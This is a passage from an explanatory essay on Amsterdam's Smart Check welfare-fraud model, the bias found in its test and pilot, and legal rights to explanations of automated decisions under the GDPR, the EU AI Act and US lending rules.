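Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check, an interpretable model of the same general kind as Caruana's pneumonia model. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

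The first test nevertheless found substantial bias. The city ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by journalists who obtained the model and summary results, reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The caseworkers were also biased, but against women and Dutch nationals.

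The city had chosen to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By another measure, the original model was unfair to Dutch applicants, because 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the other applicants it flagged.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the difference on the test data. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

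In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected Smart Check model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

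Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured bias in their decisions too and had not corrected it.

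Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The journalists could not explain the new bias as easily, but chance may have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the margin of error on the 3.6-point gap would be about 3.8 points. These rates are invented, but they show that a pilot of this size can't measure such gaps precisely.

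Even so, the case shows that a highly explainable model can discriminate. Anyone could see from the graphs how each of the 15 features affected the score, but not which features were acting as proxies or how next year's applicants would differ from last year's. The city discovered both biases by counting errors in each group. There was no opaque model for comparison, so the case can't show whether explainability reduced the bias.

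The city's openness did have some benefits. Journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. Officials also presented their plans to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped features such as age after it objected. The council still did not trust the experiment and asked the city to abandon it. One member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start." The council objected to using any algorithm on welfare applicants, which explaining the model could not have resolved.

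### When the applicant checks the decision

An explanation can also reduce errors if it goes to the person the decision affects, not just to the employee checking the AI. A loan applicant who is told he was refused for missing two payments knows whether he missed them, and if he didn't, he has more reason than a busy loan officer to spend an hour proving it.

European law supports this use of explanations. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

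The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might meet this requirement by telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

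Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with an AI's help. It applies to high-risk systems, including most credit scoring and systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. If such a system contributes to a decision with serious adverse effects on someone, the organisation using it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest. Postponing the definitions could in practice postpone the right too.

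For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing an application. A lender must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. It can't just say that he failed to reach the required score, but it doesn't have to explain how a reason counted against him, so "length of residence" is acceptable. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute any errors in it.

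These rules are most useful when the mistake is in the data. If the bank lists "missed payments" and the applicant has receipts, he knows what to dispute. But if the model lowered his score because of a proxy such as his postcode, an explanation of his own case doesn't show him that this is discrimination.

An explanation leads to a correction only if several things go right. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants. If half of the explanations point to the mistake, half of the applicants who receive those explanations recognise it, half of those who recognise it complain, and half of the complaints succeed, the bank will correct about six decisions.

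Complaints also correct errors in only one direction, because nobody complains about a loan that the bank should have refused. In child welfare, a family might contest an investigation, but when staff wrongly dismiss a report, the child can't contest that decision. Grimon and Mills note that families often never learn of a report that staff decided not to investigate. In Amsterdam, the investigation itself was the harm, and a successful complaint would not have undone a home visit.

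The right to contest a decision may not increase trust much either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions, and that most of them still rejected using AI for this purpose.

None of the field studies described here recorded how many decisions organisations reversed because of an explanation, which would be the direct evidence for this route. Neither Article 86 nor the American rule on reasons requires organisations to publish that number. A lender could measure the effect by randomly sending some refused applicants the minimum legal notice and others a fuller explanation, then comparing how many in each group got a mistaken refusal overturned.
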